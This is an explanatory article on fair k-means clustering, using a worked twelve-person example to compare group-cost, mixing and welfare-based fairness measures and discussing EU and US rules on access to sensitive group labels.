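# Fair k-means clustering without the sensitive attribute: balancing costs across groups

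## How k-means can serve one group worse than another

Clustering sorts records into sets of similar ones when the correct sets aren't known in advance. A bank may want to divide its customers into a few types, or a hospital its patients. K-means is probably the most widely used clustering method. The analyst picks a number of clusters, k, and the method returns k points called centres. Each record belongs to the cluster whose centre is nearest.

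We can find the "nearest" centre to a person because each record is a list of numbers, called features, such as age, income, blood sugar, latitude and longitude. These numbers define a point in space, and we can measure the distance between two points. A centre is also a point, with a value for each feature, and it represents the people in its cluster, although usually no real person has exactly those values.

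The k-means objective is to choose the centres c₁, …, cₖ that minimise

Σₓ minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖²

where x runs over all the records and ‖x − cⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance from record x to centre cⱼ. In words: take each record's distance to its nearest centre, square it, and add up the squares. The squaring matters. A record at distance 6 adds 36 to the sum, as much as four records at distance 3. Dividing the sum by the number of records gives the average cost, which the same centres minimise.

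### Lloyd's algorithm, local optima and restarts

Nobody has a method that finds the best centres both exactly and quickly on every data set (the problem is NP-hard). In practice people use a shortcut, Lloyd's algorithm, which is so common that many call it simply "k-means". It starts from k provisional centres, often k records drawn at random, and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each record to its nearest centre.
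2. Move each centre to the mean of the records now assigned to it.

The k-means algorithm stops when a round changes nothing. Neither step can raise the total squared distance. Switching a record to a nearer centre shortens its distance, and the mean of a set of points is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. (Setting the derivative of Σ(x − c)² with respect to c to zero gives the mean.) Since there are only finitely many ways to divide the records, the algorithm must end.

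However, the algorithm can stop at a poor clustering. For example, if four people are at the corners of a rectangle 10 wide and 1 high, the best two clusters pair the two people on the left and the two on the right, for a total cost (the sum of squared distances) of 1. But if the algorithm starts with its centres on the two left-hand corners, it assigns the bottom two people to one centre and the top two to the other. The centres then move to the midpoints of the long sides, where everyone is 5 away from their centre and the total cost is 100. Each person's own centre is still the nearest, so the algorithm stops. This is a local optimum, because neither reassigning people to their nearest centres nor moving the centres lowers the cost, even though a better clustering exists.

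The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the run with the lowest total cost. A popular refinement, k-means++, also spreads out the starting centres by drawing each new one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. The number of restarts needed depends on the data. In *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, Cordeiro de Amorim (2026) proposed a rule that stops once another restart is unlikely to improve the result. At the stricter of two settings, the rule used 6 to 40 restarts across 34 real data sets, with a median of 32, and reached the cap of 40 on fourteen of them. Ten restarts will therefore be enough for some data sets but not others.

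Restarts hardly help on some data. In *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) studied records from two true clusters, described by a very large number of very noisy features. They proved that almost every way of splitting such records in two is already a stopping point, so Lloyd's algorithm almost always returns the split it started with. This happens partly because each record counts towards the mean that defines its centre, and so pulls that centre slightly towards itself. Hartigan's algorithm, a variant that moves one record at a time and corrects for this pull, avoids the problem.

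Someone who finds that a clustering fits women worse than men should first rule out poor starting centers by rerunning k-means from different ones. But this procedure keeps the run with the lowest total cost, so it cannot remove a gap that exists in the clustering with the lowest possible total cost.

### Where the distance to a centre matters to people

A large distance between a record and its cluster center slightly reduces picture quality when the records are pixels, but it can hurt people when the records represent them. *Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen.

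When the points are places where people live or need help and the centre is a facility, the distance between them is one that someone has to travel. Fränti, Sieranoja and Laatikainen (2025), in *Designing a clustering algorithm for optimizing health station locations*, treated the siting of health stations in North Karelia, Finland, as a clustering problem over real patient locations, and compared three costs, including squared distance. *Optimizing ambulance location based on road accident data in Rwanda* uses k-means to split accident sites into clusters as a first step towards placing ambulances. Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian (2020), in *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations*, use polling places as their example. A voter who lives far from the assigned polling place has worse access to the vote, even if the average voter lives close to theirs.

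Cluster centres are also used to describe people. An organisation that has sorted its customers or patients into segments often treats each person as the typical member of their segment, which is the centre. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala, 2020) gives the example of market segmentation, where the centre's profile determines which services or advertisements everyone in the cluster receives. The further a customer is from the centre, the less accurately that profile describes them.

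The stakes are higher in medicine. According to the review *Type 2 diabetes*, Ahlqvist and colleagues applied hierarchical and k-means clustering to patients in Scania, in southern Sweden, and identified five subtypes of diabetes. *Randomized open-label trial of semaglutide and dapagliflozin* describes a drug trial that recruited patients with either of the two severe subtypes. A tool determined each patient's subtype by finding which of the five cluster centres was nearest to the patient's age at diagnosis, body mass index and four blood measurements.

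Centres of this kind can suit one sex better than the other. *Metabolic and proteomic signatures of type 2 diabetes subtypes* reports applying the Swedish centres to patients in Qatar. The Swedish centres and centres computed from the Qatari data gave the same subtype for 65% of the patients. Judged against the Qatari centres, the Swedish ones misclassified 46% of the women and 23% of the men. Part of the cause must be the move between countries, and the figures count changed subtypes rather than distances from the centres, so they are only indirect evidence about k-means itself. They do show that a poor fit can affect one group more than another, and patients' treatment might depend on their subtype.

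### Group average cost and the group gap

An average over the whole population hides this unevenness. In the survey *Fair Clustering*, Vakilian likewise criticizes traditional clustering objectives in general for rewarding compact clusters while often failing to account for how people from different demographic groups fare.

To see the unevenness one has to average by group. A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as sex or race, on which people should not be systematically worse served. One person's value on it is that person's group label. The group average cost is then the mean squared distance from the members of a group to their nearest centres. For a group g with n_g members,

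cost(g) = (1/n_g) Σ minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖², summing over the members x of g.

The group gap is the difference between the average costs of two groups. Each group's total cost is divided by its size, n_g, because a larger group will nearly always have a larger total cost simply by having more people. Equal average cost is one of several definitions of fair clustering.

### Twelve people on a line

A small example can produce a gap between groups. Twelve people stand on a line, and their position is their only feature. Group A has eight members, six at 0 and two at 20. Group B has four, two at 4 and two at 26. The task is to form two clusters. The line can be pictured as a road marked in kilometres, and the cluster centres as two clinics.

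If Lloyd's algorithm starts badly, with the centres at 0 and 4, the six people at 0 go to the first centre and the other six go to the second, which moves to their mean, (2×4 + 2×20 + 2×26)/6, or about 16.7. The people at 4 are now 4 away from the first centre and 12.7 from the second, so they switch. The first centre moves to (6×0 + 2×4)/8 = 1 and the second to (2×20 + 2×26)/4 = 23. After that nothing changes. Any other pair of distinct starting positions leads to the same result, which is also the optimum here. Its total cost is 60, while cutting the line in either of the other two places gives more than 500.

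| Position | Group | People | Nearest centre | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | A | 2 | 23 | 9 |
| 26 | B | 2 | 23 | 9 |

Group A's average cost is (6×1 + 2×9)/8 = 3, and Group B's is (2×9 + 2×9)/4 = 9. The average over all twelve people is 60/12 = 5, and the gap between the two groups' averages is 6.

These costs are squared distances, which exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Members of B are all 3 kilometres from a clinic, and members of A are 1.5 kilometres away on average. B's cost is therefore three times A's, while its members travel twice as far on average. Nobody in either group travels more than 3 kilometres, but most of A has a clinic next door and nobody in B does.

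### Why the larger group pulls the centre

The gap comes entirely from the left-hand cluster. Its centre is the mean of its members' positions, so it lies closer to the six people at 0 than to the two at 4.

Suppose a cluster holds a members of A and b members of B, and the two groups' means within that cluster lie a distance L apart. The centre then sits on the line between those means, at distance L·b/(a + b) from A's and L·a/(a + b) from B's. In the left-hand cluster, a = 6, b = 2 and L = 4, so the distances are 1 and 3. The distances are inversely proportional to the head counts, and k-means squares them, so a threefold majority here produces a ninefold difference in cost per member. The right-hand cluster has two members of each group, so its centre falls halfway between them and both groups have a cost of 9 per member. If the left-hand cluster instead had two members of A at 0 and six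 of B at 4, its centre would move to 3, and the cost per member would be 9 for A and 1 for B.

The calculation is correct. Moving the left-hand centre from 1 to 2 would lower the cost for each of the two people at 4 by 5 (from 9 to 4), but raise it for each of the six people at 0 by 3 (from 1 to 4). The total would rise by 8, so the move is worse by the k-means objective. The overall average is the group averages weighted by group size: 5 = (8/12)×3 + (4/12)×9. Lowering B's average cost by one unit therefore reduces the total half as much as lowering A's by one unit. A very small group has almost no weight. If a group makes up 1% of the population and starts with the same average cost as everyone else, its cost could double and the overall average would rise by only 1%.

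Abbasi and colleagues illustrate the same situation in two dimensions, with many red points and fewer blue ones in each cluster. Every centre ends up beside the red points, although each cluster contains the two colours in the same proportion as the population. Reddy, S K and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* that when hospitals cluster patients or banks segment customers, centres that fit a majority well can describe a smaller group poorly.

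A gap can also come from differences in how spread out the groups are. Within a cluster, a group's total squared distance to the centre is the scatter of its members around their own mean plus the number of members times the squared distance from that mean to the centre. The larger group's pull on the centre affects only the second part. A group whose members differ a great deal from one another will have a high average cost even if the centre is exactly on its mean. The twelve-person example has no scatter, because all the members of a group within a cluster stand at the same spot, so the whole cost comes from where the centres lie.

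### Why leaving out the attribute does not close the gap

K-means found the centres from the twelve positions, without using the group labels. If the labels were removed, the centres would still be at 1 and 23, and the four people in B would still have a cost of 9 each. But nobody could notice the disparity, because calculating each group's average cost requires knowing who belongs to it.

Contrary to a common hope, a method can treat groups differently even if it never receives the sensitive attribute. In the example, adding the label as a second feature, 0 for A and 1 for B, and running k-means again gives the same two clusters, with centres still at 1 and 23 on the line. With or without the attribute, the average cost on the line is 3 for A and 9 for B.

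The gap survives because the groups occupy different places in the feature that remains. If A and B were spread over the line in the same proportions, every pair of centres would give them the same average cost. Real groups are rarely spread alike. Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann (2026), in *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, call removing the sensitive feature generally ineffective, because other features, such as income or height, may still be correlated with it. They cite a study of college admissions by Lee and colleagues, in which removing race from a decision support system made the top-ranked pool of applicants less diverse without making it academically stronger. That system ranked people rather than clustering them, so the study supports the general point about removing a sensitive feature but doesn't measure the effect on k-means.

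On US census records, Ghadiri and colleagues found that the standard k-means algorithm gave women an average cost up to 15% higher than men's.

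## Choosing what to equalise

The 15% figure for women comes from comparing two group average costs. In the same census records, Ghadiri and colleagues found a larger gap by race, with the average cost for Asian and Pacific Islander people up to four times that for white people. Anyone who wants to narrow such a gap must first decide what to equalise, because a clustering can treat two groups alike by one measure and very differently by another.

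### The smallest worst group average cost

In 2020 Ghadiri's team and Abbasi and colleagues independently proposed the same objective. It is to choose the k centres that minimise

max_g cost(g),

the largest of the group average costs. The usual name for this is socially fair clustering. Under this rule a small group counts as much as a large one.

In the twelve-person example, the best centres by this rule are at about 1.5 and 23.9. Both groups then have an average cost of about 5.4, whereas under plain k-means the average was 3 for A and 9 for B. The total cost rises from 60 to about 65.

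Requiring equal costs allows solutions that serve everyone badly, as Abbasi and colleagues point out. If both clinics stand at kilometre 12.3, each group has an average cost of 128.3. The gap between groups is zero, but all twelve people live further from a clinic than under plain k-means. Minimising the largest group cost excludes this solution, because it gives the worst-served group a cost of only 5.4.

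With two groups, the costs usually come out equal anyway. As long as one group has the higher cost, moving the centres towards its members lowers that cost and raises the other group's, until the two are equal. The gap remains only if a group still has the higher cost when every centre is at the mean of that group's members in the cluster, because moving the centres further would raise its cost. Ghadiri and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed division of people into clusters, no choice of centres can lower the better-served group's cost without raising the higher one.

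Very small groups are a problem for this rule. A group of ten people with unusual features can determine the centres for thousands of others, and its average cost depends heavily on who happens to be in the data.

### Cost relative to what each group could get alone

The worst-group rule does not account for how spread out a group is. Suppose there is one centre and two groups of equal size, A and B. Half of A is at −10 and half is at 10, while all of B is at 6. With the centre at c, A's average cost is 100 + c² and B's is (6 − c)².

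| Rule | Centre | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain k-means | 3 | 109 | 9 |
| Smallest worst group cost | 0 | 100 | 36 |
| Equal cost | −5.3 | 128 | 128 |
| Equal excess over own best | 3 | 109 | 9 |

A's cost is at least 100 wherever the centre is. The worst-group rule moves the centre from 3 to 0 to lower A's cost by 8%, which quadruples B's cost.

The alternative is to compare each group with the best it could have if the centres served nobody else. A's own best is 100 and B's is 0. At the plain centre, 3, each group pays 9 more than its own best, so by this measure the plain clustering is already fair. Abbasi and colleagues write the excess as

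(1/n_g) × (total cost of g − lowest total cost g could have alone).

They also define a version that divides the two totals instead of subtracting them, which can behave very differently. In the example the ratio is undefined because B's own best cost is zero. If B is slightly spread out, with half at 5 and half at 7, the ratio is defined, and minimising the larger ratio puts the centre at about 5.5. A's cost is then 130 and B's is 1.3. A small extra cost for a compact group looks large because it is divided by a tiny number.

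Abbasi and colleagues compare this choice to one in classification, where a model sorts people into categories such as "lend" and "don't lend". Equalising absolute cost resembles statistical parity, which requires the same rate of decisions in every group. Equalising relative cost resembles equality of opportunity, which compares error rates and so allows for differences between the groups. They argue informally that a single clustering can equalise both only if the groups would have the same lowest cost when clustered separately, or if everyone can have a cost of zero.

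In their own data, the two measures disagree. They took samples of 150 women and 150 men from US census records and formed three clusters, using average distance instead of average squared distance. The average was 35,264 for women and 32,351 for men, compared with 34,499 and 31,528 when each group was clustered alone. Women were therefore 9% worse off in absolute terms, but sharing the centres raised their average by 765 and the men's by 823. In a bank sample of 50 married and 250 single customers, married customers were worse off by both measures. The averages were 948 for married customers and 665 for single ones, though each group could have had about 657 alone.

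The choice between the measures should depend on whether a group's spread is a good reason for serving it less well. If A's members live far apart because the only housing they can afford is scattered, the relative measure builds that disadvantage into the benchmark. If the centre is a customer profile, and no single profile could describe A well, it makes little sense to make B's profile less accurate for A's sake.

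The relative measure is also harder to compute. Finding a group's own best clustering is a k-means problem, so with several centres the answer has to be estimated. Otherwise, the two measures can be handled in much the same way. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (2021) treats a general version of the worst-group objective in which every point has a weight. Setting the weight to one over the group's size gives the absolute measure, and setting it to one over the group's own best total gives the ratio.

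### Group utility and the difference principle

Simoes, Deepak P and MacCarthaigh (2022), in *Exploring Rawlsian Fairness for K-Means Clustering*, measure benefits instead of costs. They define a person's utility as the largest distance between any two people in the data, minus that person's distance to the nearest centre. A group's utility is the average over its members.

They connect this to the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". Applied to clustering, the principle means choosing the clustering that makes the lowest group utility as high as possible. This is again the worst-group rule, but with plain distances instead of squared ones. The principle also explains why the worst-group rule tolerates a remaining gap. In the example with one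 centre, B is much better off than A when the centre is at 0, but no other centre would be better for A. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so its use here is an analogy.

Comparing utilities as a ratio can make a large gap between groups look small. In the twelve-person example, members of A are 1.5 kilometres from a clinic on average and members of B are 3. Utility is a constant minus this average, and the constant is the largest distance between two people, here 26 kilometres, so the utilities are 24.5 and 23. B's average squared distance is three times A's, yet its utility is only 6% lower. If one more person lived at kilometre 1,000, with a clinic of their own, the constant would be 1,000 and B's utility would be only 0.15% lower, although the other twelve people's distances would be the same. The difference of 1.5 kilometres doesn't depend on the constant,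 so a report should give that difference and not a ratio of utilities.

### Fairness inside each cluster

Two groups can have similar average costs overall but opposite gaps in different clusters. Fairness inside each cluster requires the groups to have similar average costs in every cluster. The socially fair centres in the twelve-person example don't meet this requirement, although the gaps cancel out in the overall averages. In the left-hand cluster, A's members have a cost of 2.3 and B's have 6.2, while in the right-hand cluster A's have 14.9 and B's have 4.6.

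This matters if each cluster is a separate service, such as a clinic with its own patients, because someone poorly served by one clinic doesn't benefit when another clinic serves their group well. Minimising the largest cost of any *cluster* is a different aim, which does not depend on group membership.

*UniFair* (2026) considers the boundaries between clusters as well as the centres. A small change in a measurement may move a person near a boundary into another cluster. The paper measures separation fairness by a group's average distance to the nearest boundary, and aims to maximise this distance for the group where it is smallest. In the experiments, separation and group average cost captured different kinds of unfairness, and an algorithm that combined them reduced both disparities for a modest increase in total cost.

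### Proportional mixing and fairlets

Proportional mixing, the most common definition of fair clustering, does not depend on distance, unlike the measures so far. It requires every cluster to contain the groups in roughly their population shares. If a third of the population belongs to B, then about a third of each cluster should too. The analyst sets lower and upper limits on each group's share, which every cluster must meet.

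Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018) started this line of research with *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*. Their motivation was disparate impact, the US legal doctrine that a decision rule can discriminate through its results even if it never mentions race or sex. For two groups, they define the balance of a cluster as the smaller group's head count in it divided by the larger group's. The balance of a clustering is that of its least balanced cluster, and ranges from 0, when some cluster contains only one group, to 1, when every cluster is half and half.

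Proportional mixing suits clusters that lead to different treatment, as when a bank offers each cluster a different loan package or a recruiter shows each cluster advertisements for jobs at a different level of pay. Who gets into a good cluster then matters more than how close each person is to their cluster's centre. *Socially Fair Center-based and Linear Subspace Clustering* (2022) makes a related distinction, linking mixing to representational harm and group average costs to quality-of-service harm.

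To find a mixed clustering, Chierichetti and colleagues first divide the population into fairlets, which are very small sets with the right mixture. In the twelve-person example, each fairlet has one member of B and two members of A. The method picks a representative from each fairlet, clusters the representatives with an ordinary algorithm, and assigns every member to their representative's cluster. Any union of correctly mixed fairlets is also correctly mixed, so the final clusters need no further adjustment.

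The quality depends on the fairlets, and finding the best ones can be NP-hard. Fixing them before choosing the centres can also waste distance. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Clustering via Alignment*, avoid this by alternating between the two steps. For groups of equal size, they match each person x in one group with a person y in the other. The pair's average cost with a shared centre μ is then

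‖x − y‖²/4 + ‖(x + y)/2 − μ‖².

The first term is the cost of pairing these two people, and the second is the ordinary cost of clustering their midpoint. Improving the pairs and the centres in turn lowers their sum. In a small example with four people in each group, this gave a cost of 9.82, compared with 10.22 for fairlets, and both clusterings were perfectly mixed.

### How mixing can leave one group far from its centres

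Exact mixing works very badly in the twelve-person example. Two thirds of the population belong to A, so each cluster must have two members of A for every member of B. The best way to do this under the k-means objective puts the two people at 20 with one of the two people at 26, and everyone else in the other cluster. The centres are at 22 and about 3.8, so one person at 26 must travel 22 kilometres to a clinic while the other travels 4.

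The total cost is about 604, ten times that of plain k-means. Group A's average cost is 11.7 and Group B's is 127.5, so the gap has grown from 6 to about 116. These results depend on the limits set on the share of B in each cluster, though. The plain k-means clusters are 25% and 50% B, so if the analyst accepted any share in that range, plain k-means would meet the limits and the total cost would not rise.

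Abbasi and colleagues give two cases in which mixing is the wrong goal. The first is drawing electoral districts that each elect one representative. If 60% of voters support one party and every district has the same mixture as the whole region, that party wins every seat. Splitting up a minority this way is a form of gerrymandering called "cracking". The second is choosing where to put polling places. Abbasi and colleagues cite a study which found that, in the 2016 US presidential election, voters in predominantly black neighbourhoods waited 29% longer than voters in white ones. A rule about the racial mixture at each polling place doesn't control how far voters travel or how long they wait.

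They also measured the effect of mixing on four data sets, again using average distance:

| Data | Groups | Standard clustering | Mixed clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | majority / minority | 0.514 / 0.678 | 0.430 / 3.476 |
| Iris flowers | setosa / versicolor | 0.169 / 0.256 | 0.101 / 2.819 |
| Census | female / male | 34,492 / 35,083 | 34,019 / 35,876 |
| Bank | married / single | 627 / 682 | 622 / 694 |

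In every case, mixing made the worse-served group worse off and helped the other group slightly. The harm was severe only where the groups have very different features, as in the first two rows. In the two data sets about people, mixing raised the worse-served group's cost by about 2%. These results come from small samples and a single mixing algorithm, so the 2% may not carry over to other data.

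Improving the group average costs can in turn undo the mixing. Ghadiri and colleagues compared the two approaches on census and credit data and found that the mixing method did not equalise the costs, while their own method did not produce mixed clusters. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (2023) proves that the two goals can be completely incompatible. For example, the data may consist of several communities far apart, each with all its members at one point, with exactly one centre available per community. Placing one centre in each community gives everyone a cost of zero, and any other arrangement makes the largest group average cost infinitely many times higher. If each community consists of a single group, any clustering within a finite factor of the best group costs therefore has no mixing.

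### When a fairness rule lowers welfare

Dickerson and colleagues object to both approaches because neither starts from what people gain or lose. In their model, a person's utility depends on the distance to the centre and the outcome that comes with the cluster. Their standard example is a school, where pupils may care about both the journey and the school's diversity.

Mixing can harm both groups. If they live in separate districts, balanced schools may mean long journeys for nearly everyone. Socially fair clustering, which minimises the worst group cost, can also do harm. In one example, plain clustering produces two well-mixed clusters, but socially fair clustering replaces them with clusters that assign nobody from one group to the centres at the top. If those centres offer something valuable, the excluded group may be better off under plain clustering.

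They also show that two mixed clusterings can have about the same total cost even though one assigns the red group to distant centres and the other assigns the blue group to them. The price of fairness (the cost of the fair clustering divided by the cost of the unconstrained one) is therefore about the same for both.

Their main theorem combines the problems in one example. There are two regions with equal numbers of each group, and four centres. A person at distance d from their centre has utility

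(3r − d) + 3r × balance of their cluster,

where r is a fixed distance. In the first region, mixing means travelling at least 7r, so utility is at most 3r − 7r + 3r = −r. In the second, mixing is cheap, and utility can reach 3r − r + 3r = 5r. Mixing everywhere therefore gives an average of at most 2r. Socially fair clustering mixes nowhere, and also gives at most 3r − r = 2r. Mixing only in the second region gives 2r in the first and at least 3r − 2r + 3r = 4r in the second, which is an average of at least 3r for each group.

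The result depends on how much people value mixing. If a fully mixed cluster is worth w × r instead of 3r, the same calculation shows that the compromise is better whenever w is between 1 and 5. Below that range, socially fair clustering does at least as well in this calculation, and above it, mixing everywhere may be best. So the theorem is a good argument against applying either rule automatically, but it gives little guidance on which is better for a particular school system.

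### Welfare-centric clustering

Three of the four authors of that critique later proposed a remedy. Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2026), in *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, define a group's disutility, which is to be as small as possible, as

D_g = [λ × (total squared distance of g) + (1 − λ) × Σᵢ |Cᵢ| × v(g, i)] / n_g.

Here |Cᵢ| is the size of cluster i, and v(g, i) is the amount by which g's share of that cluster falls outside the permitted range, or zero if the share is within it. The analyst chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set the importance of distance relative to mixing.

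In the plain clustering of the twelve people, with no tolerance, the mixing part is 1/6 per member for A and 1/3 for B. With λ = 1/2, A's disutility is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1/6, or about 1.6, and B's is about 4.7. Distance dominates here because of its unit. The mixing part can never exceed 2 per member, but squared distance has no limit, and if the positions were in metres, B's average cost of 9 would become 9 million. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale their data first so that the two parts are of similar size, since λ = 1/2 doesn't otherwise give them equal importance.

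The Rawlsian objective minimises the largest group disutility, and the utilitarian objective minimises the sum of the groups' disutilities. With λ = 1, the Rawlsian version is socially fair clustering, and the utilitarian version is k-means with each person weighted by one over the size of their group, so that each group has equal total weight. In the twelve-person example, the utilitarian centres would be at 1.6 and 24, and the larger group, A, would be slightly worse off, with an average cost of 5.9 compared with 4.9 for B.

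The algorithm has two stages:

1. Choose the centres by distance alone, with a socially fair algorithm for the Rawlsian objective or weighted k-means for the utilitarian one.
2. Keep those centres and decide who goes to which, taking mixing into account. A linear programme first solves a version in which a person may belong partly to several clusters. A rounding step then gives each person a single cluster, and changes the number of people from each group in each cluster by less than one.

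If the first-stage method has a cost at most α times the best possible, the final k-means objective is at most 6 + 4α times the optimum, plus a term that shrinks as the population grows relative to the number of clusters. This guarantee is weak, since the factor is 10 even with a perfect first stage. The method therefore has to be justified by experiments.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on two sets of census records, grouped by sex, and one of credit card customers, grouped by marital status, with 4 to 15 clusters. They compared it with plain k-means, socially fair or weighted k-means, and an earlier method that mixes the groups as far as possible under a limit on total cost. The Rawlsian algorithm had a lower worst-group disutility than all of these. The utilitarian algorithm roughly tied with the earlier mixing method at λ = 1/2 and did as well or better at other values. A test on bank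 customers with three marital groups covered only the utilitarian version, because the socially fair code they used has guarantees only for two groups. With 10,000 to 20,000 records and four clusters, a run took about 15 to 55 seconds on a laptop.

These comparisons use the score that the new algorithms were built to minimise, so they show that the algorithms work but not that the people in the data would be better off. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of λ, the permitted shares and the objective to people who know the setting, in consultation with those affected. An analyst who cannot justify a value for λ may do better to report distance and mixing separately.

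### Matching the measure to the use

| Use of the clusters | What to equalise or limit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People travel to the centre, or the centre describes them | Largest group average cost | A tiny or very spread-out group dictates the centres |
| Groups differ in spread, and spread should not earn extra help | Excess over each group's own best | It can excuse an existing disadvantage |
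| Each cluster is a separate service | Group costs inside each cluster | Small head counts make the averages unreliable |
| Clusters receive different loans, adverts or other treatment | Each group's share of every cluster | Some people end up far from their centre |
| Both distance and the mixture matter, as in schools | Disutility that combines the two | The result depends on λ and the units |

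## Deciding who may see the group labels, and when

All these ways of comparing groups need the group labels, yet researchers often say that fair methods work "without the sensitive attribute". In some papers this means that nobody who builds the clustering has the labels, and in others it means only that the labels are not used as features.

### Four levels of access

The phrase has at least four meanings, which differ in what the builders of the clustering know at each stage.

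| Level | When placing the centres | When repairing a finished clustering | When assigning a new person | At audit | Methods that become possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Labels are not features, but help to place the centres | True labels | True labels | Usually no label needed | True labels | Socially fair centres, proportional mixing |
| (b) Labels come in only afterwards | Nothing | True labels | No label needed if the repair only moved centres | True labels | Plain k-means, then moving centres or people |
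| (c) Only guesses or error-prone labels exist | Guesses | Guesses | A guess, if anything | Guesses, perhaps with true labels for a sample | Methods that allow for errors in the labels |
| (d) The builders have no labels | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | True labels, if an outside auditor holds them | Attribute-blind methods, which see no group labels, true or guessed, at any stage |

The socially fair method of Ghadiri and colleagues is at level (a). The labels affect the centres' positions, but each person still goes to the nearest centre. Once the clinics in the twelve-person example are at 1.5 and 23.9, a newcomer at kilometre 10 goes to the first one without telling anyone their group. But under proportional mixing, if a cluster already has as many members of B as the limits allow, whoever assigns the next person has to know whether that person belongs to B.

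Level (b) suits an organisation whose compliance team is allowed to see the labels but whose analysts are not. At level (c), the labels may be guesses based on names or addresses. In *Probabilistic Fair Clustering*, Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2020) assume that the analyst knows only each person's probability of belonging to each group. They keep the expected share of each group in every cluster within set limits.

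Level (d) is the strictest, and published results for it can mislead. In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) studied classification rather than clustering. They trained models to predict reoffending and income without using race, then used race to score the predictions. Because their test data included race, they could show that their method worked. A company without race data could use the same method but couldn't check whether it had worked on its own customers.

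### Why the labels are missing

Many online platforms choose not to ask users for demographic attributes. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, attribute this to privacy concerns and the potential for misuse. A list of customers' ethnicity can leak, and a later manager may find other uses for it. Dutch population registers, for example, recorded religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews.

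Other companies, including Meta and LinkedIn, invite users to state their group. Some people will decline, and they may differ from those who answer. If the two members of A at kilometre 20 declined, A's average cost would appear to be 1 instead of 3, and the gap between the groups 8 instead of 6.

The law is the other main reason, and it changed on both sides of the Atlantic in 2026.

### European rules on sensitive data

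Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include data on ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an analyst who wants to compare women with men needs only an ordinary legal basis for using personal data. Exceptions that could cover ethnicity include explicit consent and, under Article 9(2)(g), substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides a basis for the processing.

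Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 provided such a basis for bias checks, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed. Six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with Article 4a. The new article also covers deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, and systems that are not high-risk.

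For these additional cases, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Clusters that determine a patient's treatment could plausibly meet this test, while clusters that determine which newsletter a customer receives probably wouldn't. In every case, the organisation must meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
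- The organisation protects the data with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, limits their reuse, and controls and documents access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

Under the first condition, measuring a gap between ethnic groups is easy to justify, because the features alone can't reveal it, but correcting the gap is harder to justify if an attribute-blind method would narrow it enough. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended a narrower rule, which would allow this use of sensitive data only where the risk of harm from bias is demonstrably serious, according to the CADE Project's *EU data protection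 bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate...*.

A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the institutions could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its position. One proposal is a new exception in Article 9 for sensitive data in AI development. An earlier note from the Council presidency suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" data, such as a stray mention of someone's illness in a training set. With that limit, the exception would be of little use to an analyst who deliberately collects group labels.

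### US lending: a ban on asking and a duty to ask

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, and from considering these traits in a credit decision. A lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, but it must tell applicants that they do not have to answer.

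Mortgages are the main exception. Regulation B requires lenders to request ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age from people applying for a loan to buy or refinance their main home. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, larger lenders must also report applicants' ethnicity, race and sex to the government. A mortgage lender can use these recorded labels to measure each group's average cost, while a credit card company usually has to guess the labels. But even a mortgage lender would take a serious legal risk by using race to place the centres if the clusters influence who gets credit.

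Congress created a similar duty for small-business loans in 2010 and, where feasible, barred the people who decide on an application from seeing the applicant's answers about race and sex. This effectively puts the decision-makers at level (d) and gives the auditors true labels. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) describes a new rule that narrows this data collection.

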